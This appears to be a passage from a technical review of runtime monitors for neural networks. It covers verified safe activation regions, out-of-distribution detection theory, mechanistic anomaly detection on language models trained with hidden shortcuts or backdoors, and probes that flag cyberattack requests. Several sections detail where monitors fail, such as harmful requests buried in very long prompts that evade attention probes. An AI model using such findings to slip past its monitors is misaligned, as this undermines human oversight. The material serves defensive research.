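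In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues write premise 1 as a search for an activation in the box that leads to an unsafe output. The premise holds if a verifier, a program that proves such properties, shows that no such activation exists. When an activation falls outside the box, premise 2 fails and the proof no longer guarantees a safe output. The output may still be safe, but the system needs a fallback such as slowing down.

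### A two-neuron example

Suppose the monitored layer has two neurons, the output is y = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 1, and y must not exceed 4. Three benign recordings gave the activations (1.0, 0.5), (1.5, 1.1) and (2.0, 1.5), so the fitted box is 1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 2 and 0.5 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds the output by taking the worst end of each interval. For the upper bound, a neuron with a positive weight takes its largest value and one with a negative weight its smallest. The lower bound reverses this:

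max y = 2·2 − 3·0.5 + 1 = 3.5

min y = 2·1 − 3·1.5 + 1 = −1.5

These two sums prove that every activation in the box meets the requirement. Outside the box, the monitor raises an alarm for both (2.0, 0.2), which gives 4.4 and breaks the requirement, and (0.8, 0.8), which gives 0.2 and meets it.

The proof also limits how far the engineer can widen the box to avoid false alarms. A margin δ on every side raises the upper bound by 2δ + 3δ, so the proof fails once δ exceeds 0.1.

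A stricter requirement, y ≤ 3, fails on the original box, although the outputs for the three recordings were only 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5. The upper bound of 3.5 comes from the corner (2, 0.5), which is far from all the recordings because the two neurons rise together. In the data, h₁ − h₂ never exceeded 0.5. Adding this limit lowers the upper bound to 1.5, but the monitor then has to check the difference too.

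For a deeper network, the same calculation proceeds layer by layer, but it ignores how neurons depend on one another, so the bounds get looser with each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared interval arithmetic with a method that tracks these dependencies. On a transformer (the kind of network used in language models) with 265,000 parameters, the second method gave bounds that were 79.5% tighter but took about 54 seconds per input.

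### A steering network from Audi

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied the method to an Audi network that reads a camera image and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". The steering condition is a simple inequality on the output, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels, so they trained a concept detector for it on the same layer as the box. The verifier then searched the box for an activation that triggers the detector and produces a far-left output.

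They fitted the region to training images from a stretch of German motorway, in varied weather and lanes. Allowing every possible image would have produced textureless counterexamples, which experts reject as unrealistic. They also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons in some cases, as in the example above, because intervals alone were often too loose.

The proof ruled out steering far left on a right-hand bend. It could not rule out steering straight ahead, which is a serious gap because a car that goes straight on in a sharp bend leaves the road. Cheng, Huang and colleagues suspect that the proof failed because of the network itself.

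Using a concept detector also makes the proof depend on the assumption that the detector fires whenever the road bends right. If the detector misses a bend, the proof doesn't apply, even when the activation is inside the box. Suppose 20% of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 2% of those. Then 0.4% of all images show bends that the proof doesn't cover. At ten images per second, that is one such image every 25 seconds on average.

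Some detectors failed. The one for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because layers near the output discard information that the steering doesn't depend on. Monitoring a late layer reduces how much of the network must be verified, but the engineer then has fewer concepts to use in the statement to be verified.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Most proofs about image classifiers show that the label stays the same for all images within a small distance of a known image. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that the regions verified this way are too small to include the images in a test set. They proposed using on/off patterns of neurons as the specification instead. Two images of the same class can share a pattern even if their pixels differ greatly, so one proof can cover both.

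A pattern can fix only some of the neurons. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that fix as few neurons as possible, because these can cover much larger regions of the input space. In a layer of 32 neurons, a pattern that fixes all of them allows one on/off combination, while a pattern that fixes 15 allows 2¹⁷, or 131,072.

These patterns are hard for people to assess. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) contrasts them with specifications that transfer to other networks and that an engineer can check against domain knowledge. But it also says that the quality and relevance of the expert-written specifications in verification benchmarks are unclear.

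### Prophecy: fit a rule, then try to prove it

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that both fits regions and proves guarantees about them. It records activations at one layer, labels each by whether the output had the desired property, and trains a decision tree on them. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions on neurons. If all the training examples on a path have the same label, the path becomes a candidate rule: "if the activation satisfies these conditions, the output has the property". To prove a rule, the tool draws boxes around the inputs and activations that satisfied it and uses a verifier to search these boxes for counterexamples.

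On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the tool proved its rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. This rule covered 78% of the fives in the validation data. A rule for the digit 2 covered only 18%. The verifier ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, after 20 minutes in total. Those three cases remain open because it found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

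Most of the successful proof follows directly from the rule's own bounds. The rule concerns a final layer with ten neurons, apparently one per digit. It requires the neuron for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to be below that value, so the neuron for 5 must exceed those eight. Only the neuron for 9, which the rule allows to reach 2,664, required more work.

The proven region may be very small. If the first proof attempt fails, the tool shrinks the region to a single recorded activation and finally to a single recorded image, for which the proof is certain to succeed. The proofs also assume that the pixels stay within the recorded ranges, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a monitor that checks only the rule.

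Gopinath and colleagues also fitted rules to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, but tested these only on data. Their results suggest that, without a proof, even a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence. The rule for correct classification had no exceptions among the training images. On the test images, the reported percentages imply that it held for 69 of the 100 that CLIP classified correctly and 34 of the 49 that it got wrong. The rate was about 69% in both groups, so the rule gave no information about whether CLIP was right.

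If the inputs are simple enough to describe, a rule can also remove the need for monitoring. An engineer can prove that every input with property A leads to an output with property B by proving that every input with A satisfies the rule and that every input satisfying the rule leads to an output with B. Gopinath and colleagues suggest this for networks such as ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose five inputs describe the state of the aircraft.

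### Statistical guarantees for a monitored network

Bensalem and colleagues consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice, because the environment is too uncertain, and propose a statistical guarantee for a network together with its monitor. Like Wu and colleagues, they fit some boxes to correct decisions (good boxes) and others to errors (bad boxes). For a good box, the guarantee has the form

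P(error rate in the box ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

One way to obtain ε is to use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the error rate observed in n cases. If the network was wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases in a box, its true error rate there is at most 1% + 3.9% = 4.9%, with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin from 3.9 to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million cases in that box. The bound holds only if the cases were not used to draw the box, so the engineer has to set some recordings aside for this calculation.

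A second estimate covers how often future inputs will land in the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates to future work, so their proposal does not yet give a guarantee for the whole system.

The statistical approach needs only labelled images, not a formula, so it can address whether the network's outputs match the real world, which a proof over a box can't. But like Hoxha and colleagues' guarantee, the bound applies to an average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the recordings, so the network can still be wrong every time on some rare kind of input inside a good box.

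### Checking a certificate during operation

Verification can also take less computation if part of it happens while the machine is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for barrier functions, the tool from robotics that BarrierSteer also uses. The barrier in this paper is a trained network that takes the machine's physical state as input. The network certifies safety only if it meets the conditions for a barrier function.

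Checking these conditions in every state takes a lot of computation. A grid with 100 points per dimension has a trillion points in six dimensions, while covering a single path at the same spacing takes about 100. Since the machine's future path is unknown, the monitor can compute a region that contains every state the machine might reach within a few seconds and check the conditions only there. If the barrier is a network built from max(0, z) units, it is linear wherever the same units are active, which makes the check much simpler.

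For the guarantee to hold, each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds and finish within ε seconds, where ε is the time between observations and h is how much warning the machine needs. For example, if a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and is observed every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. Under these conditions, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu prove that the monitor raises a warning before the machine enters a region where the certificate fails. They tried the method on a satellite rendezvous task.

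The proof assumes that the predicted region contains the machine's future states. A car on an unexpectedly slippery surface, like the one in Cao and Bansal's simulation, could leave that region.

### What the proof is about

A verifier needs the required property as a mathematical formula. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) points out that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one. Other properties are easier to formalise, for example that small changes to an image don't change its label, or that a credit decision ignores a sensitive attribute. A language model outputs a score for every possible next token at each step. An engineer could write a formula requiring one token to score higher than another, but there is no such formula for "the answer doesn't help anyone commit fraud".

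Proving that a network has a property also doesn't show that the property is enough to make the system safe. A car that never steers left on a right-hand bend can still drive straight off the road. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) therefore uses a neural network verifier to prove that the network has the property, and a general proof assistant to prove that the property makes the whole system safe. The second proof needs a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and that model may be wrong.

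### How large a network can verifiers handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual comparison of verifiers, held in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. A tool that its developers wrote in two months using Claude Code came second with 3,108.

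The networks in these problems were mostly small.

| Kind of network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Largest image classifier | 138 million |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 |

The competition's largest network appeared in only 18 problems, some of which involved changing a single pixel. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with roughly 200 million parameters each, so even a region fitted just before its last layer would leave more parameters to verify than that network has. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certified the output of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, for at least 27 of 30 samples under tiny perturbations, but its work on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 covered only individual layers.

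The sentence-classifier benchmark comes closest to a fitted region for language. Each region is the smallest box around the vectors that a language model produces for several rewordings of a sentence. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives every vector in the box the same label. The proof covers only the small classifier, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The competition still has a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

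One response is to design the system so that only a small part needs verification. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), a large model interprets images and instructions, but a network with two layers of 32 neurons chooses the robot's action. The small network receives distance or position readings, along with a vector from the large model. A fixed function keeps every number in that vector between −1 and 1. The box defined by these bounds therefore contains every vector the large model can produce, so no monitor has to check whether a vector falls inside it.

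A verifier identifies the combinations of readings and vectors for which the small network acts safely, and a runtime shield replaces unsafe actions elsewhere. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations in their test environments with this method. But the guarantee is probabilistic, because the verifier relies on sampling and may include a small share of unsafe cases in the certified region. The method also works only for requirements that the sensor readings can express, such as keeping a distance from obstacles.

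## Does unfamiliar mean unsafe? The evidence from out-of-distribution detection

Few safe regions come with a proof. Without one, the case for a region fitted to benign activations depends on the assumption that unfamiliar activations are a warning of bad behaviour. Researchers have tested this assumption most in work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. In the usual experiment, a network learns to classify one collection of images. A detector must then use the network's activations or outputs to distinguish new images of the same kind from images in another collection.

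### Three questions behind one alarm

A monitor whose safe region was fitted to benign data measures only whether activations are unusual. People may also read its alarm as a sign that the input comes from another distribution or that the model is about to behave badly, but each of these three conditions can occur without the others.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs, which it was bound to misclassify because it had no label for them. The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

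A model can also remain mostly accurate on a new distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a ten-class classifier by a factor of two, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented. The classifier also got 6.3% of the unaltered images wrong, and a perfect novelty detector would accept all of those.

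Unusual activations can accompany good answers too. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to use a faulty shortcut whenever certain names appeared in the prompt. The shortcut sometimes gives the right answer. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance detected the shortcut with an AUROC of 0.83 in those cases and 0.79 when the answer was wrong. Someone who cares only about the answer would count alarms on right answers as false, but someone who cares how the model reached its answer would want those alarms too.

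### When activations don't contain the difference

Li and colleagues think the confusion of dogs with cats results from how classifiers learn. Training on cats and trucks rewards features that separate those two classes, but does not reward features that separate cats from dogs. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce the same activations, a monitor cannot distinguish them, whether it uses boxes, ellipsoids or nearest neighbours.

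To measure how much of the difference is missing, they used four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took activations from the last layer before the output, for familiar images and for images from another collection, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. They call it the Oracle because it learns from the new images, which the builder of a real detector doesn't have. They treat the gap between the Oracle's AUROC and 1 as irreducible error, so an AUROC of 0.92, for example, would mean a loss of 0.08 however the detector is designed.

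"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the Oracle's boundary is flat and a curved one might separate activations that a flat one can't. But when Li and colleagues compared six standard detectors across twelve models, the best of them consistently scored below the Oracle.

Larger models reduce this error slowly. The largest model tested was trained on internet-scale image data and still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs chosen to fall outside the 1,000 classes.

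### Relevant directions are hard to choose in advance

Even when the activations contain the difference, a detector can miss it if it also measures many irrelevant features. Suppose benign activations have 512 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and new inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in the first feature. A monitor that measures distance in that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. The Mahalanobis distance over all 512 features has an AUROC of about 0.58, because the shift adds only 9 to the average squared distance, which has a standard deviation of 32 for benign activations.

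Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real classifiers. They computed the directions in which familiar and new images together varied most, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and measured the Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, this method nearly matched the Oracle's performance.

But they needed the new images to choose the directions, and the choice didn't transfer. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on Textures, a collection of surface patterns, and on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. Similarly, in the invented example, a monitor that reads only the first feature has an AUROC of 0.5 if the next kind of new input is shifted in the second feature instead. Photographs of striped cloth and of an unfamiliar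 plant presumably differ from ImageNet in different ways, so each needs its own directions.

This is generally a serious problem for regions fitted to benign recordings, because those recordings don't show which directions matter. Labelled examples do, but only for the harms that someone has labelled.

Detectors that use the network's confidence instead of its activations have a related weakness. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network assigns low confidence to any one label even though the photographs are familiar. Confidence separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, detectors of this type missed more than 60% of new images on average at a 5% false positive rate.

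Li and colleagues report even higher miss rates for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same false positive rate, confidence-based detectors missed over 95% of examples from the SNLI dataset and over 92% from the QNLI dataset. The SNLI result is weak evidence of a safety problem because SNLI poses the same task as the training data, so the model may well have answered most of it correctly.

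### The remedies that Li and colleagues tested

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combining activations with output confidence | No consistent gain over using one of them |
| Training the classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers | Better detection of most new classes, but over 10% lower accuracy on altered images of familiar classes |
| Estimating uncertainty about the network's weights | Detection became worse as the amount of training data grew |
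| Adding a class for "anything else" | Worked only when new inputs resembled the examples given for that class |
| Larger models and more training data | Slow improvement, with errors left in the largest model |
| Modelling the distribution of familiar data directly | A better model of the data often gave worse detection |

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, into the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class was in effect a region fitted to labels, and it generalised mainly to inputs similar to its labelled examples.

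The failure of density models is less intuitive, since a model of familiar data would seem to be exactly what a novelty detector needs. By Bayes' rule, however, the odds that an input x is new are proportional to

p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)

A density model supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and new data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model scores −2 and 2 as equally anomalous, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left of all the data, scores larger numbers as more anomalous and reaches 0.92.

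They saw the same thing with the Gaussian fit on ImageNet activations. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that ignores how the features vary, the fit to familiar data got worse and detection steadily improved. The covariance matrix was decisive in the earlier two-neuron example because the unusual point lay in a low-variance direction, but real novel inputs need not differ from familiar data in such a direction.

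### What benign data can teach in principle

Better engineering might fix some of these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study mathematically which ones no method could fix. They consider a set of possible situations, each with a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of new inputs, and a share of inputs that are new. Detection is learnable if a single method, given only familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in every situation as the number of examples grows.

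Fang and colleagues' first impossibility result comes from overlap between familiar and new inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, and new ones are spread evenly between 1 and 3. A number between 1 and 2 could be either. If 10% of the traffic is new, the best rule accepts such numbers, and if 90% is new, the best rule rejects them. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both. When every situation is possible, no family of detectors that contains at least two different rules can avoid this problem. They prove a similar result for AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the share of new inputs.

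Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. Detection is still unlearnable under three conditions:

- For every input, the family contains some rule that would flag it.
- The family has limited capacity, in the sense that there is a largest set of inputs it can divide in every possible way.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a rule in the family may accept.

Fixed-size neural networks with continuous inputs generally meet these conditions. Limited capacity normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable, so detection is harder in this respect.

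The third condition fails if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images, but this helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many inputs and a single familiar class, detection is learnable only if the family contains essentially every possible rule. There are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no real network could represent every way of dividing them into familiar and unfamiliar.

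A more practical positive result applies when only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of these distributions, one rule in the family is close to the best both on the familiar data and on every kind of new data that could accompany it. Fang and colleagues expect this condition to hold for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style, but they conclude that we should not expect a universal detector.

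Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They point out that Fang and colleagues require a uniform guarantee, which would let a builder compute in advance how many examples are enough. A weaker requirement is that the method eventually stops with a good detector, even if nobody knows beforehand how many examples it will need.

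| What the builder may assume | Learnable without an advance bound | Learnable with an advance bound |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new data don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a known maximum diameter |
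| No overlap, and the familiar data occupy a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum diameter |

Their general method accepts an input only if it could not be new in any situation consistent with the examples. With a gap of τ, this means accepting every point within τ of a recorded example. A nearest-neighbour monitor with k = 1 and threshold τ has the same safe region, so the theorem gives a condition under which that simple monitor works.

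The advance bound can be very large. In 512 dimensions, covering a single ball of diameter 4τ takes at least 2^512 (about 10^154) balls of radius τ. Real activations fill only a tiny part of such a ball, which may be one reason practical detectors do better than the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks have convenient properties.

The gap also has to exist in the space the monitor reads. The dog and cat images in Li and colleagues' paper differ, but the classifier's activations for them overlap, so none of the positive results in the table applies to a monitor that reads only those activations.

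### Errors instead of novelty

Guérin and colleagues conclude, more radically, that a monitor should detect the model's errors rather than novelty. They call the set of inputs that a model handles correctly its scope, and an input outside it "out of model scope". One advantage of this target is its clear definition. As they brightened the images further, their classifier's accuracy kept falling, to 55.2% and then 37.9%, and nobody can say at which step the images stopped belonging to the original distribution. It is much easier to determine whether the classifier is right about a given image.

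To find the most protection novelty detection could offer, they simulated a perfect detector, which flags every new input and no familiar one. They tested it with two network designs and 27 test sets, covering new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. Even when the new inputs came from new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median experiment, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and attacks.

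The tests probably make novelty detection look more useful than it is, because they include so many new inputs. If a classifier gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong and one input in a hundred belongs to a new class, then 10,000 inputs would produce about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on new ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the errors on new images, which are 14% of the total.

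Which monitor looks best also depends on the target. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but it had no such lead in detecting new inputs.

It also matters for fitting the region. Their classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the activations of such images tend to be outliers, so including them stretches the boxes. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a paper on novelty detection, instead moves extreme activations towards the centre of the training data, and reports better detection on two standard benchmarks.

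*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts the error-based definition, which is the better one for classifiers. The definition still requires judgement, because the measured error rate depends on which altered or new inputs the tester includes. For a language model, someone also has to decide what counts as an error.

### A defence of novelty detection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) argues that novelty monitors and error monitors complement each other. The paper tests three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle against written limits, such as a distance of at most three nautical miles. The second checks whether four statistics of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges,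 fall within their range in the training data. The third fits boxes to activations just before the output, using only correct detections.

The network misclassified 20% of normal test images. Dario and colleagues report flagged images as shares of the whole test set. The following rates are recalculated as shares of the images the network got wrong and of those it got right.

| Monitor | Normal images: wrong / correct ones flagged | Heavy noise: wrong / correct ones flagged | Dense fog: wrong / correct ones flagged |
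|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about position and angle | 23% / 20% | not tested | not tested |
| Image statistics | 20% / 19% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 94% |
| Boxes on activations | 20% / 8% | 6% / 46% | 27% / 13% |

On normal images, the image statistics did hardly better than flagging a fifth of the images at random, while the boxes gave some information about errors. Under heavy noise, the boxes flagged a far larger share of the images the network got right than of those it got wrong. Dario and colleagues explain that the disturbance affects the network's internal computation, and therefore also a monitor that depends on it. Using the image statistics meant rejecting every noisy image, which was sensible because the network was wrong on 82% of them. In dense fog, rejecting every image meant discarding the 71% that the network still got right.

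Their defence of the novelty monitor is that such conditions are rare, so a pilot can do without the system whenever they occur. This is a good argument for a coarse check on the input before it reaches the network, but a weaker one for treating unfamiliar activations as a sign of novelty. Dario and colleagues want to stop calling activation monitors OOD detectors, because an unusual activation may come from a strange input or from an error the network makes on an ordinary one. Together, the three monitors flagged 48% of the normal images the network got wrong and 39% of those it got right, which they consider too many lost images for a safety-critical system.

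### Unusual reasons in language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection, a version of the idea for language models, is meant to avoid equating novelty with danger. Johnston and colleagues trace it to a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. People collect cases where they can verify that the model behaved well, and a detector learns the patterns of the model's internal processing in those cases. The detector should raise an alarm when the model produces an output by some other process. A harder question that the model answers in the usual way should pass, even though it is unlike the trusted cases.

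Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for this. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. Each trained model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake if it contains Bob. In addition questions with Bob in the prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

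Mallen and colleagues trained a probe for correct answers at each layer and combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question. Their detector used a Gaussian fitted only to the vectors from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. They then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could separate the hardest quarter of Bob's questions from the hardest quarter of Alice's. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

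These figures may overstate how well the detectors work. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and none contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by responding to the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who use the shortcut. The trusted set contained four names of the first kind, and the test used 12 other names of each kind. When they applied the Mahalanobis distance to activations from Mistral 7B, detection got worse or failed to improve on all but one set of questions.

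They tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Among those fitted only to trusted data, the local outlier factor on activations had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.82 and 0.74. A method that could also use unlabelled test data reached 0.94 and 0.79. Results differed greatly between tasks, and the next table gives the mean over detectors for each task.

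| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Whether a city has over 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the scores are low because Llama never properly learned the shortcut for hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions, which left little to detect. The science questions also had an extreme and unintended shift, with over 99% of the correct answers being "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set. But Llama did learn the shortcuts for city populations and reviews, and the average detector was still close to chance on both.

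Switching to another detector that reads activations rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. The separation between the two groups of activations mattered more. No detector did well when the squared distance between the groups' centres was below 1% of the total variance. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in image classifiers. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but not yet high-stakes ones.

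Mallen and colleagues mention in a footnote a problem that remains even when AUROC is high. The test compares hard questions with other hard questions, but a threshold would have to be set using easy ones. If difficulty alone moves activations away from the trusted set, a threshold that accepts 95% of honest answers to easy questions might reject most honest answers to hard ones, and AUROC wouldn't reveal this.

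Two methods from 2026 try to account for harmless variation more directly. Haselhorst and colleagues use a trained second model instead of a fixed linear map as the reference for each prompt's activations, so that the reference can also account for the general effects of the suspect model's later training.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare changes in loss, a measure of the network's error, instead of distances between activations. They alter the network's weights slightly in many different ways and record how each alteration changes the loss on trusted examples. They do the same for a new input, treating the network's own answer as correct. If the two losses rise and fall together, the network probably uses the same internal mechanisms for both. Suppose the loss on a trusted example is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 under three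 alterations. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of −0.5 and looks suspicious.

This method had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models with several types of backdoor. It also beat the best competing method on a standard collection of backdoored image classifiers. It takes much more compute than reading activations, because every new input has to go through all the altered copies.

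Its theoretical justification is that a hidden mechanism must depend on weights that hardly affect normal performance, because otherwise ordinary tests would expose it. This reasoning suits a planted backdoor but applies much less well to misuse of an ordinary skill, since a model may use largely the same mechanisms to write a phishing email as to write an honest one.

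## What happens when the inputs or the model change?

An operator builds a safe region once, but users keep sending new kinds of input and developers keep replacing the model. Learned and a priori regions differ most in how they treat an activation unlike any they were built on.

Suppose a layer has a single neuron. Its benign activations follow a bell curve centred on 0 and its harmful ones a bell curve centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A range fitted to benign activations might run from −3 to 3, while a probe trained on equal numbers of both groups would put its threshold at 2. If an input then produces an activation of −10, the range raises an alarm, because no benign recording came near that value, but the probe does not. The probe's estimated odds of harm for an activation h are e^(4(h − 2)), which is about 1 in 3,000 at h = 0 and about 1 in 10²¹ at h = −10. The probe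 therefore rates an activation far outside its training data as much less likely to be harmful than the most typical benign one.

A rule over named concepts raises an alarm at −10 only if a detector for one of its concepts fires. These detectors are also probes, so their outputs are equally unreliable this far from the training data.

The input at −10 could be a harmless question in a language missing from the recordings, or a new kind of attack. The range stops it in either case, while the probe lets it through. The probe does better closer to the data. An activation at 2.5 is about seven times as likely to be harmful as benign, and the probe flags it but the range does not.

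Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue for fitting regions to safe examples in language models because labelled examples don't cover the new attacks and kinds of harm that keep appearing. One of their detectors passes each activation through a sparse autoencoder and groups the safe examples into clusters. It then keeps the 1% to 2% of features that safe examples activate most often, and measures the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster. On Llama 3 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.913 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.972 for a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. On Gemma 4 26B it reached 0.856, compared with 0.901 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.983 for the probe.

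The probe scored higher on all six models tested. Its scores of 0.97 to 0.99 suggest that its labels covered the harms in the test, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of region does better on a new harm.

### Longer prompts: the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested how probes for cyberattack requests cope with changed inputs by leaving some kinds of prompt out of training.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
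|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday prompts and short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short benign questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns, benign and harmful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, benign and harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

The everyday prompts also changed between stages. The training prompts came from one Google product and the rest from another. The threshold was set on prompts without code, while the test used only coding prompts. The long benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of them from code repositories. In the harmful versions, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

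Averaging token scores made the linear probe miss nearly all the long attacks. An attention probe ought to do better, since it learns which tokens matter. It first passes each token's activation through a small network to get a vector y_j, then computes a weighted average. With one attention head, meaning one set of weights, this is

f = Σ_j e^(q·y_j)·(v·y_j) / Σ_j e^(q·y_j)

where v gives each token a score and q determines its weight. But the attention probe also missed 87.9% of the long attacks. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +4 and have weights of e^8, about 3,000 each, while all other tokens score −1 and have a weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones receive 98% of the total weight and the average is 3.9. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they receive 6% and the average is −0.7.

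Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. Each head takes its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

f = Σ_heads max_j (v_head·y_j)

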